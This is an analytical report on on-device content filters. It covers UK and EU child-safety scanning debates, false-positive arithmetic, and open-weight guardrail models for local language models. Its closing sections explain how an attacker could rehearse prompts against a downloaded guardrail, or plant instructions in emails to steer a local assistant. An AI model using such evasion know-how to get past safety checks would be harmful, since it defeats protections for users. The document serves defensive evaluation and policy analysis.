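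When a filter sends no data off the phone, its errors are hard to count. Engineers cannot collect the pictures it got wrong, so they depend on complaints and laboratory tests. Very few organisations can lawfully hold the images needed to test whether a filter stops children from being photographed nude. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, argues that safety measures work best when they are mandatory, consistently applied and open to independent scrutiny. For these filters, that scrutiny would have to include published rates of missed and wrongly blocked pictures, preferably before blocking becomes compulsory.

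### The dispute over the government's plan

Ministers argue that current filters leave too much to families. Settings differ between apps, and many parents never find them. Burnham said that companies should have to prove a user is an adult, so that children do not have to keep themselves safe. Nandy said that technology companies had failed to protect children for too long and that she would not give them the benefit of the doubt.

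Child-protection groups stress prevention. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, acted on a record 311,610 reports in 2025. In *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026), the charity argues that enforced detection on children's devices would immediately help stop the creation of new material. Removal can begin only after someone has found a picture, by which time others may have copies. The IWF also helps run Report Remove, a service for children whose pictures are circulating. Reports of sexual extortion to the service rose from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025, according to the government. Some of that rise may reflect greater awareness of the service, but it received more such reports in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

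Other supporters attach conditions. Lynn Perry, chief executive of the children's charity Barnardo's, said children who share pictures need support and should not be treated as criminals. This is a good reason for the filter not to send reports to anyone. The government says 52% of child sexual abuse and exploitation cases involve offending by children aged 10 to 17 against other children, so a filter that reported to the police might report many children.

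The messaging company Signal rejected the plan on the day Starmer announced it, in a statement called "Surveillance Is Not Safety". Signal argued, as TechSpot reports, that the plan would normalize inspecting private content before people can send or see it. It predicted that governments would extend inspections to other material, because such powers "never remain narrowly scoped". It also objected that the plan would give Apple, Google and Microsoft more control over people's most personal information. Signal wants better-funded education, stronger social services and limits on AI platforms instead.

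Supporters reply that a local block is the private option. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told the Guardian that client-side scanning was "the least evil approach" but still created an infrastructure for scanning messages. Both points are right, but nobody currently checks most of an adult's pictures, so even a local block would be an intrusion.

A nudity classifier is harder to adapt to other uses than a list of fingerprints. Searching for a particular protest photo takes only one new entry in a fingerprint list, but a classifier would need a newly trained model. An operating-system update can deliver that model, though, and once a law requires every app to pass pictures through a filter, the rest of the system is already in place. Apple has already extended its filter from nudity to gore and violence, and has added a way to send reports to Apple. Those changes serve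 the user and were announced openly, but they show that widening a filter on millions of phones is a routine engineering task, so any limit has to come from the law and from outside inspection of the software.

A ban on reporting would be the most useful such limit. It would keep a wrongly flagged picture from exposing anyone to the police, though it would not stop a government from censoring more kinds of pictures. The June announcement required companies to act without collecting any data, and the law could make that a permanent duty. The duty should also cover the age check, which is the part of the plan most likely to create a record of who did what.

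### Extending the block to adults

Some politicians want to make filters compulsory. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords proposed an amendment requiring phones and tablets supplied in the UK to have technology that blocks people from viewing, making or livestreaming child sexual abuse images (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Manufacturers could develop their own technology or buy another company's. In November a cross-party group led by the Conservative peer John Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips, who was safeguarding minister until May, called for compulsory filters on every phone and tablet, whatever the user's age (Bergmann's *Großbritannien* (2026)).

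To find abuse images on an adult's phone, this filter would have to recognise nudity, as a filter for children does, and also tell whether the person shown is under 18. That is difficult even for people when the person could be 17 or 19. Matching images against a list of fingerprints would avoid that judgment for known images but could not recognise a livestream. Abelson and colleagues object to training a classifier directly on abuse images because a model on the phone could leak them.

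Developers could instead combine a nudity classifier with one that estimates age. Because the filter would block a picture only if both classifiers flagged it, it would miss more pictures than either classifier alone, as with paired fingerprint functions. It would also block some lawful pictures of young-looking adults by misjudging their age. An adult user could not lift the block by proving their own age, because the filter estimates the age of the person in the picture.

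The adversary changes again. Nearly everyone affected would be innocent, but the few people the filter targets would have strong reasons to defeat it. Scheffler and Mayer guess that most offenders would not bother to evade a filter. If they are right, even a weak one would prevent some viewing. But someone who already hides illegal activity has more reason to make the effort than a curious teenager.

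Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026) presents the civil-liberties case against this wider proposal. The group's head of advocacy, Jack Coulson, called the software "experimental AI spyware" that would place the whole population under suspicion. He warned that it would censor innocent family photos, that companies might use private pictures to train AI, and that governments might later use the technology for wider surveillance. He also argued that it would do nothing to bring abusers to justice, and that the police, already overwhelmed by reports, need more resources for targeted work.

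The warning about family photos is well founded, because such a classifier could misjudge a picture of a toddler in the bath. The warning about AI training applies only if pictures leave the phone, which a local block does not require. Coulson is right that a filter without reports would catch nobody, but adding reports would make every error far more dangerous. He cited the National Crime Agency's concern that eight in ten people convicted of possessing abuse images avoid prison. In June the same agency had welcomed controls on children's devices, so it evidently does not see policing and prevention as alternatives.

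Existing law does not provide for either version. On 16 November, the communications regulator, Ofcom, announced new rules under the Online Safety Act. In response to campaigners who wanted scanning on devices, Ofcom said it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The Act places duties on online services. In Murray (2026), *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister for online safety describes new codes that recommend services look for previously unidentified abuse images as well as known ones. According to Martin, this applies only to content that users share publicly.

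Ofcom did not rule out all scanning on devices. A separate power lets it order a company to use accredited software to find abuse images, including in private messages, but Ofcom had not announced that it had accredited any tool. Such an order would go to a service such as a messaging company and would not put a block in the phone's camera, so the government needs new legislation to require one.

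On 1 December, Nandy said that the government was considering requiring all smartphones to have software that blocks child sexual abuse images. *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* (Lynch, 2026) reports that about 50 Labour MPs were among those calling for companies to prevent people from viewing such images on phones and tablets. In September, the government had promised that adults who proved their age could use their devices as before.

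## The dispute over scanning encrypted messages

The nudity filters on phones keep their results on the device. Many proposals for scanning encrypted messages would send results elsewhere, because their supporters want to find the people who share CSAM as well as block the pictures. When a messaging company adopts end-to-end encryption, it gives up a check that client-side scanning would restore on the phone.

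### The case for scanning before encryption

The best-known technical case for client-side scanning is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, then technical director for cryptanalysis at its parent agency, GCHQ. They objected to treating online child abuse as a single problem. An adult grooming a child, two offenders exchanging collections and a teenager forwarding a shocking video behave differently and leave different evidence, so a measure that is useless against one may work well against another. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of these situations, though they said it needed more work.

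They proposed to address the main objections with safeguards around the software. Several independent checks would come between a match and any report to the police, so a harmless picture wrongly flagged by the first check should not get its owner arrested. To stop governments from adding other targets, child-protection organisations around the world would use a consistent list, and auditors would use cryptography to verify that it held only abuse images. However, cryptography cannot check what the listed pictures show. Apple's 2021 plan had versions of both safeguards.

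The IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* presents a narrower measure, "upload prevention", as the way to stop abuse images spreading while protecting privacy. A messaging app would fingerprint each picture before encrypting it, compare the fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and refuse to send a match. All other pictures would be encrypted and sent as usual.

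A false match would only prevent the sender from sending that picture. But blocking also reveals to the sender that the picture matched, which Apple's protocol was meant to hide. Apple could hide the result from the phone's owner only because its servers received it. A filter that sends no reports has to act where the user can see it, so it becomes an oracle that an attacker can use to test which pictures match.

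Ross Anderson, one of the fourteen researchers who wrote *Bugs in our pockets*, answered Levy and Robinson in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). He welcomed their wider view of the problem but thought the debate should begin with children at risk of violence and with what local police, teachers and social workers need. He called it magical thinking to expect artificial intelligence to replace those workers.

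### Evasion, and how many offenders would bother

Abelson and colleagues write that knowledgeable adversaries can evade both fingerprint matching and classifiers. Supporters of scanning can accept this and still want the filter, because a person who forwards an abuse video to a group chat may never have thought about detection, and blocking such messages reduces the number of copies in circulation.

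Facebook published some evidence for this view in *Preventing Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2021). More than 90% of the material it reported over two months in late 2020 was identical or very similar to material it had reported before, and copies of just six videos made up more than half of the total. The company also examined 150 accounts it had reported, and estimated that over 75% of the people behind them had shown no malicious intent. Some had shared a video out of outrage.

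These figures suggest that checking for a short list of known files could stop a lot of sharing. They are weaker evidence about offenders, because they cover only people Facebook caught, and matching known files was one of the main ways it caught people. They also support blocking files more than reporting users, because someone who forwards a video in disgust would probably stop if the app refused to send it, but would become a suspect if the app reported it.

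None of this shows how offenders would behave if every phone had a scanner and everyone knew about it. Scheffler and Mayer knew of no research on that question. The answer may differ between the groups that Levy and Robinson distinguish. Two people who trade collections can agree on a workaround once and use it for years, and they have far more to lose if caught than someone who carelessly forwards material.

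Defenders also have to keep up with offenders who adapt. According to Abelson and colleagues, how often a curator must update a list depends on how fast the producers of the material react, and updates can be needed daily in a contest like the one over email spam. When the filter runs on phones, offenders also receive every update.

If nobody could extract or query the filter, offenders could no longer test altered pictures in private, so it would be much harder to evade the filter that way. They could still encrypt a file before giving it to the messaging app, or use an app that does not scan. Making the filter harder to inspect therefore weakens the argument that offenders can evade scanning, but does not eliminate it.

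### False accusation

An attacker can try to incriminate someone by sending them a harmless picture that the filter wrongly matches to an entry on the list. Hiding the filter well would largely prevent this, and the independent checks that Levy and Robinson want would also help.

The attacker can instead plant a real abuse image on the victim's phone. This requires no knowledge of the filter, so keeping the filter secret doesn't prevent it. Every further check would confirm the match because the image is real, and only an investigation into how it got there could clear the victim.

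Most false flags would occur without an attacker, because prohibited messages are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose people send 10 billion messages in a day and one in a million is prohibited, which makes 10,000. A classifier that detects 90% of them correctly flags 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages, that adds about 10 million flags, and only about one flag in 1,100 is correct.

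In general, if a share p of messages is prohibited, and the filter flags a share d of those and a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on f. Raising the detection rate in the example from 90% to 100% would find another 1,000 prohibited messages but would not reduce the 10 million false flags. For half the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.1 million. One in 1,000 is already lower than the rates for typical classifiers in Scheffler and Mayer's survey.

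Human reviewers could not easily check 10 million flagged messages a day. At 30 seconds a message, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or a full working day for some 10,400 people. In 2021, Abelson and colleagues put Facebook's total number of human moderators at 15,000. The reviewers would also spend nearly all their time reading innocent private messages.

Matching known images can work far better. The next table shows the results for the same 10,000 prohibited messages if half of them contain an image already on the list and the matcher wrongly flags one message in 100 million.

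| Invented example, 10 billion messages | Classifier for new material | Matching of known images |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited messages flagged | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Prohibited messages missed | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | About 10 million | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.09% | 98% |

The matcher misses every new image, including one a blackmailer has just obtained from a child. Its advantage also depends on its very low error rate, because at one in 1,000 it would produce as many false flags as the classifier. Still, a company can aim for 98% of its flags to be correct when it scans for known images. For new images or conversations, no published error rate is anywhere near low enough for half the flags to be correct.

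Even if a second check wrongly confirmed only one in 1,000 of the classifier's false flags, about 10,000 false flags would remain, compared with at most 9,000 correct ones.

### Expansion to new targets

Governments were considering targets beyond child abuse before anyone had deployed a scanner for messages. Abelson and colleagues point to EU governments' 2020 resolution on encryption, which covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. They expect courts to order the blocking of intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners to sue to have their material blocked too. They argue that only policy limits a scanner to abuse images, and that a software update could extend it to text, voice and video.

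Supporters can reply that a company could just as easily widen a search on its own servers, and that most companies have been checking uploads against lists of abuse images for years. This is a reasonable point about messages that a company can already read, but the scanner would make it possible to search encrypted messages, which nobody can do now.

Researchers have tested whether someone could widen a matching system without its users noticing. In *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose* (2023), Jain, Cretu and colleagues trained a fingerprint function that recognised copies of known images as well as an ordinary function did, and also identified one chosen person's face 67% of the time. It did not work as a general face recogniser, so someone testing it on other faces would have had little reason to suspect anything. Adding a single image to the list was enough to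 turn on the hidden function.

Such a system could work without being on the target's own phone. If anyone else photographed the target and sent the picture, it could trigger a match, and the operator could learn where the target had been and with whom.

Hooda, Labunets and colleagues assumed a less powerful attacker in *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (2024). Their attacker did not change the fingerprint function and only added entries to the list, to detect pictures taken at a particular place. When these entries made up 0.2% of the list, the system flagged more than 30% of such pictures. In most settings, a system that was better at recognising altered copies of abuse images was also better at this surveillance. A filter that tolerates cropping and changes of light will tend to match two different photographs of the same room, so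 engineers cannot easily improve one ability without improving the other.

Both studies support the argument that a promise to look only for known images is a weak technical limit, but neither shows that an operator could search for other content unopposed. Reviewers would see a face or a room instead of an abuse image, so the operator would need their cooperation or a way to bypass them. If the filter blocked pictures without reporting anything, the operator would learn nothing from a match.

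Hiding the filter makes this problem worse, because outsiders can't inspect it while the operator still can. Even a public filter is hard to check fully, because Jain and colleagues designed their function to pass the obvious tests, and nobody can tell from a list of fingerprints what the original material shows.

### New weaknesses on every device

A scanner has to read a person's messages or pictures, take instructions from outside the device and, in many designs, send something back. Abelson and colleagues argue that this makes the scanner itself a target. Most phones and computers have security flaws, and someone who took control of the scanner could use it to search the device. They list hostile states, criminals and the owner's partner among the possible attackers.

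Antivirus software also reads everything and takes regular updates. The researchers reply that it works for the user, while a scanner works against them. This difference in purpose would not make antivirus software any harder to break into, but it does affect what users can do afterwards. They can remove an antivirus program they no longer trust, but they would have to keep running a compulsory scanner even if they knew it was unsafe.

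The risk a scanner adds depends on its design. An intruder gains less from a component that returns only a yes or no to the messaging app than from one that can upload pictures to a server. In both cases the weakness comes from putting privileged software on billions of devices, and even perfect secrecy about the model and the list would not remove it. Secrecy would only make it harder for outside researchers to find flaws before criminals do. The exception is a model trained on abuse images, because people who have a copy might be able to extract its training data.

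Abelson and colleagues say they can find no design that would help the police substantially without seriously risking the privacy and security of law-abiding people. Because the scanner would examine everyone's messages, they regard it as bulk interception carried out by millions of devices, and say that any country that prohibits bulk interception must prohibit this too. They contrast it with software that the police install on a particular suspect's device. The distinction between searching everyone and searching suspects has come to dominate the negotiations in the European Union.

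### The EU proposal, 2022 to 2025

On 11 May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would oblige online services to detect, report and remove CSAM. It also covered grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Authorities could order a service to scan, and the proposal did not exempt encrypted messages, so an encrypted service would have needed something like client-side scanning to comply with an order. Opponents called the plan "Chat Control".

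The European Parliament's committee for civil liberties adopted a much narrower version on 14 November 2023, and Parliament confirmed it as its negotiating position on 22 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026). Only a court could order a search, and only of particular users or groups suspected on reasonable grounds. Parliament excluded encrypted messages.

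The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took two years longer. In late 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council, dropped mandatory scanning to end the deadlock. A diplomat quoted in Agence Europe's *Online child abuse content* said that the new draft removed most of what the Commission's proposal would have added, but that governments could not agree on anything more ambitious. The governments agreed on their position on 26 November 2025. Under that position, as *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes it, platforms would have to assess the risk that people use them for abuse, and national authorities could order them to remove or block illegal material. Companies would be permanently allowed, but not required, to scan, and the Commission would consider within three years whether to make scanning compulsory.

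| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 | Interim regulation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to scan | Authorities, by order | A court, by order | The company | The company |
| Whose private messages | Potentially every user's | Suspects' | Potentially every user's | Potentially every user's |
| What for | Known images, new images, grooming | Known and new images | Known images, new images, grooming | Known images, new images, grooming |
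| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | No duty to decrypt or give access | Excluded |

Parliament and the Council both moved away from making encrypted services scan everyone. Parliament kept mandatory scanning but limited it to suspects, while the Council made no scanning mandatory and allowed companies to keep searching all their users' unencrypted messages.

### The interim regulation of July 2026

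EU law protects the confidentiality of electronic messages, so a company that scans them voluntarily needs an exception. A temporary exception had existed since 2021, but Parliament and the Council failed to agree on an extension. Parliament voted the extension down on 26 March 2026, and the exception lapsed on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*. The lapse therefore offers little evidence of what happens when companies stop scanning.

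The Council revived the exception that summer, although its chair acknowledged that it had never before adopted a position after Parliament had rejected a proposal in this way. Parliament voted at second reading on 9 July (European Parliament, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 23 July (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, 2026). The resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 applies until 3 April 2028.

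The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) excludes all messages to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied. The future tense keeps the exception from covering scans made just before the phone encrypts a message, which someone could otherwise defend as scans of unencrypted messages. The regulation also contains the more usual assurance that it does not weaken encryption. That assurance alone would do little to settle the dispute, because supporters of client-side scanning maintain that scanning leaves the encryption intact.

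The regulation treats known and new material differently, as the base-rate example would suggest. A person must confirm a newly discovered image or a suspected case of grooming before the company reports it to the police or a child-protection organisation. Matches with known images require human oversight, but a person does not have to confirm every case. Software that scans text may look only for patterns that point to possible abuse and must not be able to determine what a conversation is about.

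Companies must also publish the number and proportion of false positives for each technology they use, first within six months and then every January. These reports could give outsiders figures they have mostly lacked. But they will cover scanning on servers, so a good result would not show how well the same filter would work on phones that offenders can take apart.

### The talks on a permanent law

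In a note of 22 June, the Council of the EU described encrypted services as falling within the permanent law, but wrote that the law creates no obligation to decrypt messages or give access to them. Other accounts often report that negotiators have "excluded" encrypted messages. For example, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, reports a provisional agreement to leave encrypted content out, citing leaked negotiating papers that Meister (2026) published in June in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*.

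The two accounts may describe different parts of the law. An encrypted service could have to assess risks and answer to regulators without having to scan anything. But a rule that no company has to give access is weaker than a rule that excludes encrypted messages from the exception for scanning. Under the weaker rule, a company could choose to scan on its users' phones, and users could only accept this or leave the service.

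This difference became urgent at the end of November. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the German Bar Association warned that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association said this could allow client-side scanning. It based its reading on a leaked document, and the proposal was only a bargaining position. According to the anoni.net digest, France had said that governments had already agreed, as a concession to Parliament, to give up scanning encrypted content.

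The two sides have hardly moved on unencrypted messages. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that they failed to agree at their sixth round of talks on 29 September. Alexandersson (2026) summarises the chair's account of that meeting in *Chat Control 2*, a post on a Swedish campaign blog. In that account, the Council's negotiators had no mandate to accept orders aimed at specific suspects. Some governments opposed such orders, and others opposed any order that would lead to scanning everyone.

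Governments also disagree about what companies should be allowed to look for. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, at least nine countries wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Several others wanted to leave out grooming, and some wanted to include only known images. By then Parliament also wanted to restrict searches to known images, although its 2023 position had included new ones. Spain's representative argued for wider scanning, citing more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had found on TikTok.

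The base-rate problem supports the position of the countries that want to scan only for known images, at least when everyone is scanned. It matters much less under Parliament's model, in which a judge approves a search of people already under suspicion, because a far larger share of their messages may be prohibited. In the invented example, if that share rose from one in a million to one in 1,000, the share of correct flags would rise from 0.09% to about 47% with the same classifier. However, such a search cannot find anyone the police do not already suspect, and a victim may depend on that person being found.

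Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* on 26 November that the Council was apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders of Parliament's political groups. A possible deal that emerged soon afterwards would combine permanent voluntary scanning with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft told Reuter that combining mass surveillance with targeted measures is not a compromise between the two. Breyer (2026), a long-standing opponent of the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

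The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. Reuter wrote that day that negotiators were far from certain to finish at the next round, due on 8 December. If they do not, the interim regulation, which excludes encrypted messages, stays in force until April 2028.

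## Guardrail models that run beside a local language model

Running a language model on one's own phone or computer can give privacy similar to that of end-to-end encryption, because no company receives the conversation. Any check for harmful requests or answers must then also run on the device. A guardrail model can do this by classifying requests to the language model, or its answers, as allowed or not.

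Many developers of guardrail models publish the weights, whereas phone makers and browser companies didn't intend outsiders to have the weights of their filters. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares 35 openly released guardrails.

### From a conversation to a verdict

When someone asks a local chatbot how to get back at a colleague, the application first sends the request to the guardrail, which may also need a description of prohibited content, such as harassment. The guardrail returns either a label or a score that the application compares with a threshold. The application then passes the request to the chatbot or refuses it. It can check the chatbot's answer in the same way, usually together with the request, because an answer like "yes, twice a day" can't be judged without the question.

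Most guardrails are language models that their developers have trained to give verdicts. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes one that takes a written policy, such as a ban on hate speech, together with the text to check. The prompt asks whether the text violates the policy. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

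score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. An application with a threshold of 0.7 would block the text, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would allow it. Google's full formula has two extra settings that can pull scores towards the middle. Google takes the highest score to get a single verdict on several policies.

Developers usually set a guardrail's threshold so that it wrongly flags an acceptable share of harmless, curated examples. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that real users' messages can differ a lot from those examples, so the same threshold may produce a very different false-positive rate once people use the application.

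### Speed and accuracy on a phone

Meta released a guardrail for phones in 2024. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company shrank it from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes. Meta removed 4 of the model's 16 layers and stored most of the remaining weights with 4 bits each. It also cut the list of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model could produce from 128,000 to 20, since the model only has to write "safe", or "unsafe" and the numbers of the violated categories. Training the model to imitate a larger Llama Guard recovered some of the lost accuracy.

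On a Motorola Razr phone, the guardrail took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, then generated at least 30 tokens a second. In Meta's own tests, it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless examples in English and 13.5% in German, compared with 4.0% and 3.2% for the version with 8 billion parameters (weights). Its F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful items caught) and precision (the share of flags that are correct), was 0.904 in English, compared with 0.939 for the larger version. Fedorov and colleagues recommend the larger version where possible.

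Newer guardrails also check what AI agents do on a phone. *MobileGrail* (2026) tests small models that examine screenshots while an agent operates apps. On a recent Android device, a model with 2 billion parameters took a median of 4.7 seconds per check and used 3.67 gibibytes of memory. A hosted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, took 5.1 seconds from the same device, including the time to send the data. Keeping the screen's contents on the phone therefore added no delay in this test, though it used a lot of memory.

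Nearly five seconds is still slow for a check that may run before every action. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail on server hardware that is meant to finish 90% of its checks in under 100 milliseconds, excluding network delays. Part of the difference comes from guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guardrails with and without this step on the same data and found that reasoning did not improve accuracy. The version without it had 395 million parameters and needed about a hundredth of the computing power. Na adds that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help. In *MobileGrail*, shortening the reasoning cut the average delay by 19% but raised the false-positive rate to 14.3%.

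Apple includes guardrails in its Foundation Models framework, which lets apps use the language model built into its operating systems. According to Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), the guardrails check everything that goes into the model, including the app developer's instructions, and everything that comes out. When they block something, the app receives an error and the developer decides what to tell the user.

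Apple adjusted these guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives and changed them again for iOS 27, according to Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026). Neither presentation gives an error rate. A developer testing iOS 27 reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that the guardrails had blocked a harmless request about a snooker player. The developer asked whether the app could also use the more permissive plain-text setting for structured data. With an open-weight guardrail, the developer could have looked for the cause and changed the threshold without waiting for Apple.

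### Releases available in late 2026

The successors to Llama Guard and ShieldGemma don't directly replace the small text models. *TRACE* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4, from 2025, at 12 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the phone version. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) covers images. Many newer guardrails, like the first ShieldGemma, let the application supply its own policy.

| Guardrail | Released | Parameters | What it returns |
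|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 (Meta) | 2024 | 1.1 billion | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2024 | 2, 9 or 27 billion | A probability for each policy |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | October 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | A label, with written reasoning |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | August 2026 | 3 billion | A score for a yes/no question |
| PolicyLM (Musubi) | October 2026 | 1.7 billion | Scores for several categories at once |

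Only some of these guardrail models would suit a phone. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes running its model on a processor with the same amount. Many desktop computers have such a processor.

### Independent tests

Developers mostly report good results for their own guardrails. Independent researchers have found much larger differences, partly because they disagree about what counts as harmful.

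Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 guardrails on 79,331 English prompts. They ranked the guardrails by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging harmless content. Qwen3Guard, designed by Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025), ranked first. It labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. The table shows the effect of counting it as safe instead. The right-hand column is calculated from the published recall and precision.

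| Guardrail | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 46% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% |

The top-ranked model flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts, which would make a chatbot too frustrating to use. Under the looser reading, it would have ranked tenth. It still did better than gpt-oss-safeguard, catching almost twice as many harmful prompts with about the same false alarm rate.

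The low scores are less alarming than they look because the test largely measures agreement with an automatic toxicity scorer. That scorer had labelled the collection that supplied nearly three-quarters of the harmful prompts and all of the harmless ones. The test also counted profanity as harmful, though many applications would allow it. OpenAI's model caught only 9% of the profanity but 61% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm. Missing 39% of the suicide and self-harm prompts is a serious weakness if the policy prohibits them.

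Guardrails may also do well on published tests because their training data included the same prompts or similar ones. Young (2025) checked this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* by adding 145 new prompts to 1,300 public ones. The larger Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones, while the accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

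This comparison is flawed because 600 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that rarely flags anything would be less accurate on the new set even if it had never seen the public prompts. The three Llama Guard versions in the study caught between 4.5% and 21.8% of harmful prompts while passing nearly all harmless ones. About three-quarters of the harmful prompts were known attempts to make a chatbot break its rules, whereas Meta trained Llama Guard mainly to recognise prohibited content. Even so, those catch rates are far below what a developer would expect from Meta's F1 scores of about 0.9.

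Young also found that two guardrails sometimes produced harmful content instead of classifying the request. One was Granite Guardian, which had handled new prompts best. This can happen because a guardrail is usually a language model itself.

Rankings of guardrail models depend heavily on the test. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a set of 40 datasets from the European Commission's research centre. In Harsh and colleagues' test, the Granite model came fifth. Developers would learn more from testing the models on a few hundred examples of their own users' requests than from any of these rankings.

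### When the owner controls both models

The effect of publishing a guardrail's weights depends on whom the guardrail is meant to stop. The same weights could run on a hobbyist's laptop, inside an email app or behind a hosted chatbot.

A hobbyist who runs both the chatbot and the guardrail can switch the guardrail off. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that anyone may modify the model. Hiding the weights would achieve very little, because the owner can remove the filter instead of fooling it. The guardrail is useful to owners who want one, but it cannot keep a determined owner from getting harmful answers out of a local model.

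A computer's owner and its user are sometimes different people. If a teacher runs a chatbot on a school computer, the pupils can submit requests but can't remove the guardrail. A pupil who downloads the same guardrail at home can study it there, so publishing the guardrail weakens it somewhat. The teacher can still see what pupils ask on the school's machine, which reduces their privacy.

Apple's framework falls between these cases. Its guardrails are part of the operating system, so a phone's owner can't easily delete them. But the owner can use an app with a different language model, and since iOS 27 the framework itself has accepted other local models.

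### When the guardrail protects the owner from someone else

Suppose an email app uses a local model to summarise messages and draft replies. A stranger's message might contain abuse, or text intended to make the model act against the user's wishes. The developer adds a guardrail to catch such messages, and the user has good reason to leave it on.

White-box access matters much more here because, as with Chrome's phishing filter, the sender can privately test a message before sending it. If the guardrail is public, the sender can do this without installing the app.

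The developer can still limit the damage when the guardrail fails. Apple advises developers to keep untrusted text out of the instructions that the model follows most closely, and to add other protections so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. For example, an email app could ask the user before it sends or deletes anything. This works just as well when an attacker knows about it, so it is a better use of the developer's effort than disguising the weights.

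### When a hosted service uses the same weights

Some open-weight guardrails are also hosted on servers. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* lists a November 2025 release for the downloadable model and a January 2026 release for the hosted version. NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* describes another open-weight guardrail that the company offers as a trial service.

When a model's weights are public, a hosted service that uses the same model has less control over queries. An attacker can test requests on a downloaded copy and send the service only the one that worked, so the service loses the early warning that failed attempts would have given it.

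No published study has measured how much such a copy helps an attacker against guardrails in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues' results for image fingerprints suggest that it could help a lot, but those results may not apply to text, and a service seldom relies on one model.

Rehearsing an attack is useful only if the rehearsal resembles the real system, and the attacker may not know the service's threshold or which other checks it runs. If the guardrail takes a written policy, the company can keep that policy private. The company can rewrite the policy in an afternoon, so the policy is closer than the weights to being a legitimate secret under Carlini and colleagues' conditions. However, an attacker could still work out roughly what the policy allows by sending many queries, and a new policy doesn't remove weaknesses in how the model processes text.

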